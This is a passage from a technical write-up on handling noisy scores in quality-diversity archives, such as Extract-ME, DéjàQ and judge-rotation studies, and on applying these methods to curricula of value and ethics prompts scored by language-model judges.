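|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1 | 1 | None |
| Fixed sampling | 32 | 1 | None |
| Adaptive sampling | 1 | 8 | Elites and their challengers |
| Archive-Sampling | 2 | 2 | Every item, every generation |
| Deep-Grid | 1 | 32 | None |
| Extract-ME | 2 | 8 | A quarter of the budget |

Each method had 1,024 evaluations per generation. The tasks were to control a simulated arm, a six-legged robot, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". Before comparing the methods, Flageat and colleagues rescored the items in the final archives and moved them to their correct cells. Where the true values were unavailable, they used up to 512 evaluations per item.

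Extract-ME beat every other method on the ant task and matched the best one on the rest. Fixed sampling explored too little on the harder tasks. Deep-Grid performed poorly when errors in an item's measured features were large compared with the size of the cells. Archive-Sampling did well with 256 cells but couldn't run with 1,024, because scoring two items in every cell would have taken twice the available budget.

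In a second experiment, Flageat and colleagues added the same mechanism to an existing robot-learning algorithm. The original evaluated 128 new items per generation, while the modified version evaluated 96 new items and rescored 32 old ones. The modified version produced better archives on all three tasks, so rescoring 32 old items helped more than evaluating 32 new ones. The result may not carry over to value questions, because repeated trials average out the noise in a simulated robot's performance, but repeated ratings don't remove a judge's bias.

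*Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) instead has each cell keep every item unless another item has both a higher predicted score and greater certainty. An item with a high but uncertain score can then stay in the cell beside one with a lower but more certain score. A value cell could similarly keep a dilemma with a high but poorly tested regret estimate until the creator had time to check it.

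### What researchers have tried with language models

Flageat and colleagues' comparison included no language tasks, but *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses parts of their method. Its archive holds computer programs or pieces of creative writing, and the "soft prompts" that produced them. A soft prompt is a set of numbers that steers a language model in place of written instructions. The system keeps three evaluations for each entry, compares entries by their median score and rescores 10% of the elites each generation.

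For creative writing, with GPT-4 as the judge, this archive filled 52% of its cells, compared with 37% for the method of Bradley and colleagues. The methods differed in several ways, and Guo and colleagues tested removing other components but not the repeated scoring, so its contribution is unknown.

DéjàQ is closer to a training curriculum because its archive holds written mathematics problems. The fading of its stored scores limits how long a lucky one can protect a problem, although accurate scores fade at the same rate. When a problem appears in training, the system updates its score. Röpke and colleagues also correct the learnability estimate for the number of attempts, K:

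$$\hat{l} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})$$

where p̂ is the observed success rate. The estimate is right on average for any one problem, but the highest estimate in a cell is still likely to be too high. Suppose that the solver has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 problems, so their true learnability is 0.16. With eight attempts at each, about five problems would happen to show exactly four successes and get an estimate of 0.29, which is above the true maximum of 0.25.

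Röpke and colleagues also found that selecting for learnability can favor flawed problems, which more attempts would not fix. They generated problems for 100 rounds, estimated the learnability of each from 100 attempts, and had GPT-5-mini check whether the problems and answers were valid. Problems with higher learnability were less likely to be invalid with the original model, but more likely to be invalid after training. In the version that changed only the setting, the overall share of invalid problems also rose, from 22% to 36%. Chance can explain little of this, because each learnability estimate used 100 attempts. Röpke and colleagues suggest that a stronger solver leaves fewer new, correct problems with high learnability, so flawed ones make up more of those that remain. An ethics cell could likewise fill with ambiguous or contradictory dilemmas that reliably produce a wide spread of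 scores.

No published experiment appears to have tested these noise-handling methods on an archive of value questions.

### Designing a cell for value questions

A value cell should hold several prompts. In the noisy ethics example, the best of the ten highest-scoring candidates has a quality of about 1.09 on average, compared with 0.56 for the elite. The ten have an average quality of only 0.39, but the creator can score them again to look for the best one. Dang and colleagues also give robustness to noise as a reason for keeping more than one prompt per cell. The creator should still limit the number in each cell and keep the prompts varied.

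The creator should also use part of its budget to rescore old elites. If a round had 60,000 answers, as in eva, and a quarter went to rescoring, the creator could rescore 2,500 prompts with six new answers each. An archive with 325 cells and eight prompts per cell would hold 2,600 prompts, so each could be rescored about once per round. Alternatively, the top prompt in each cell could be rescored nearly eight times. The creator should check the prompt's category each time, so that a misfiled coding problem doesn't stay in an ethics cell.

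*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) describes a way to choose among programs that organise a language model's work with fewer evaluations. The method tests all the candidates on 30 items and keeps 30 candidates. It cuts these to 15 after 60 items and to 8 after 120, then continues testing the last eight up to 300 items. After the first cut, this takes 3,240 item evaluations, compared with 8,100 for testing all 30 candidates on every remaining item. A creator could compare the prompts within a cell in the same way, but it should keep the runners-up because the aim is to maintain a varied cell rather than find a single winner.

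#### Rotating judges and asking people

Using a different judge for each scoring would stop one model's preferences from deciding every comparison. But rotating judges share errors, as panel members do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. With ten scorings from such a group, the noisy ethics elite would be worth about 0.86, compared with 1.06 for ten independent scorings. In Kohli's experiment, when all nine judges were wrong about how two sentences were related, they often erred in the same direction. They wrongly reported a contradiction in 51% of these errors, although only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions.

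Rotating the judges also makes scores harder to compare, because some judges use a wider range than others. A prompt could become the elite only because a judge with a wide range scored it. The same judges should therefore score both the elite and its challenger, or the creator should adjust for each judge's usual spread before comparing the two prompts.

Finding errors that all the judges share requires a check independent of them, which for value questions usually means asking people. People could check the prompts and also say whether the answer the judge scored highest is better than the one it scored lowest. Where people disagree, their separate ratings would show that the question is contested.

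The developer should choose this sample at random and keep its ratings out of the selection process, or the same selection error would gradually affect them too. Hu and Tang ran a separate check of this kind, testing the first and latest instructions on 64 items that had played no part in selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The check required a tenth as much evaluation as the run's candidates. For an archive, a random sample of 100 elites would estimate the share of unsuitable prompts to within about ten percentage points. Reviewers should also see some rejected prompts, because an erratic judge can discard a good dilemma as easily as promote a poor one.

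#### Choosing which cell to draw from

The creator should draw value cells uniformly, not in proportion to their elites' scores. In the earlier table, the ethics elite scores 2.80 and the coding elite 2.56, although the ethics elite's quality is less than a quarter of the coding elite's. Drawing by score would favour the cell with the noisier judge. With a compressing judge, it would instead draw too rarely from the ethics cell, as in the twelve-cell example. Deep-Grid and Extract-ME draw cells uniformly when choosing parents, and a curriculum could do the same when choosing training prompts.

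A developer who still wants to weight cells by score could first multiply each elite's lead over its cell's average by the estimated share of variance due to quality. In the noisy ethics cell that share is 20%, which would reduce the lead from 2.80 to the correct 0.56. Hu and Tang tested this correction on 16-item samples from runs that had used 256 items for selection. The winners' average advantage was within 0.6 points of its true value with the correction and off by 5.0 points without it. In runs that used only 16 items for selection, the correction removed most of the average overstatement, but errors of up to 8.5 points remained in individual settings because all the candidates shared part of the error. Estimates of the share from a single run were also imprecise, and the correction would leave any shared bias in place.

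Uniform drawing keeps training the solver on cells where it has little left to learn. The creator could reduce this waste by using repeated scores to choose among the prompts within a cell. It could also draw less often from a cell when human reviewers, as well as the judge, find that the solver's answers there are consistently good.
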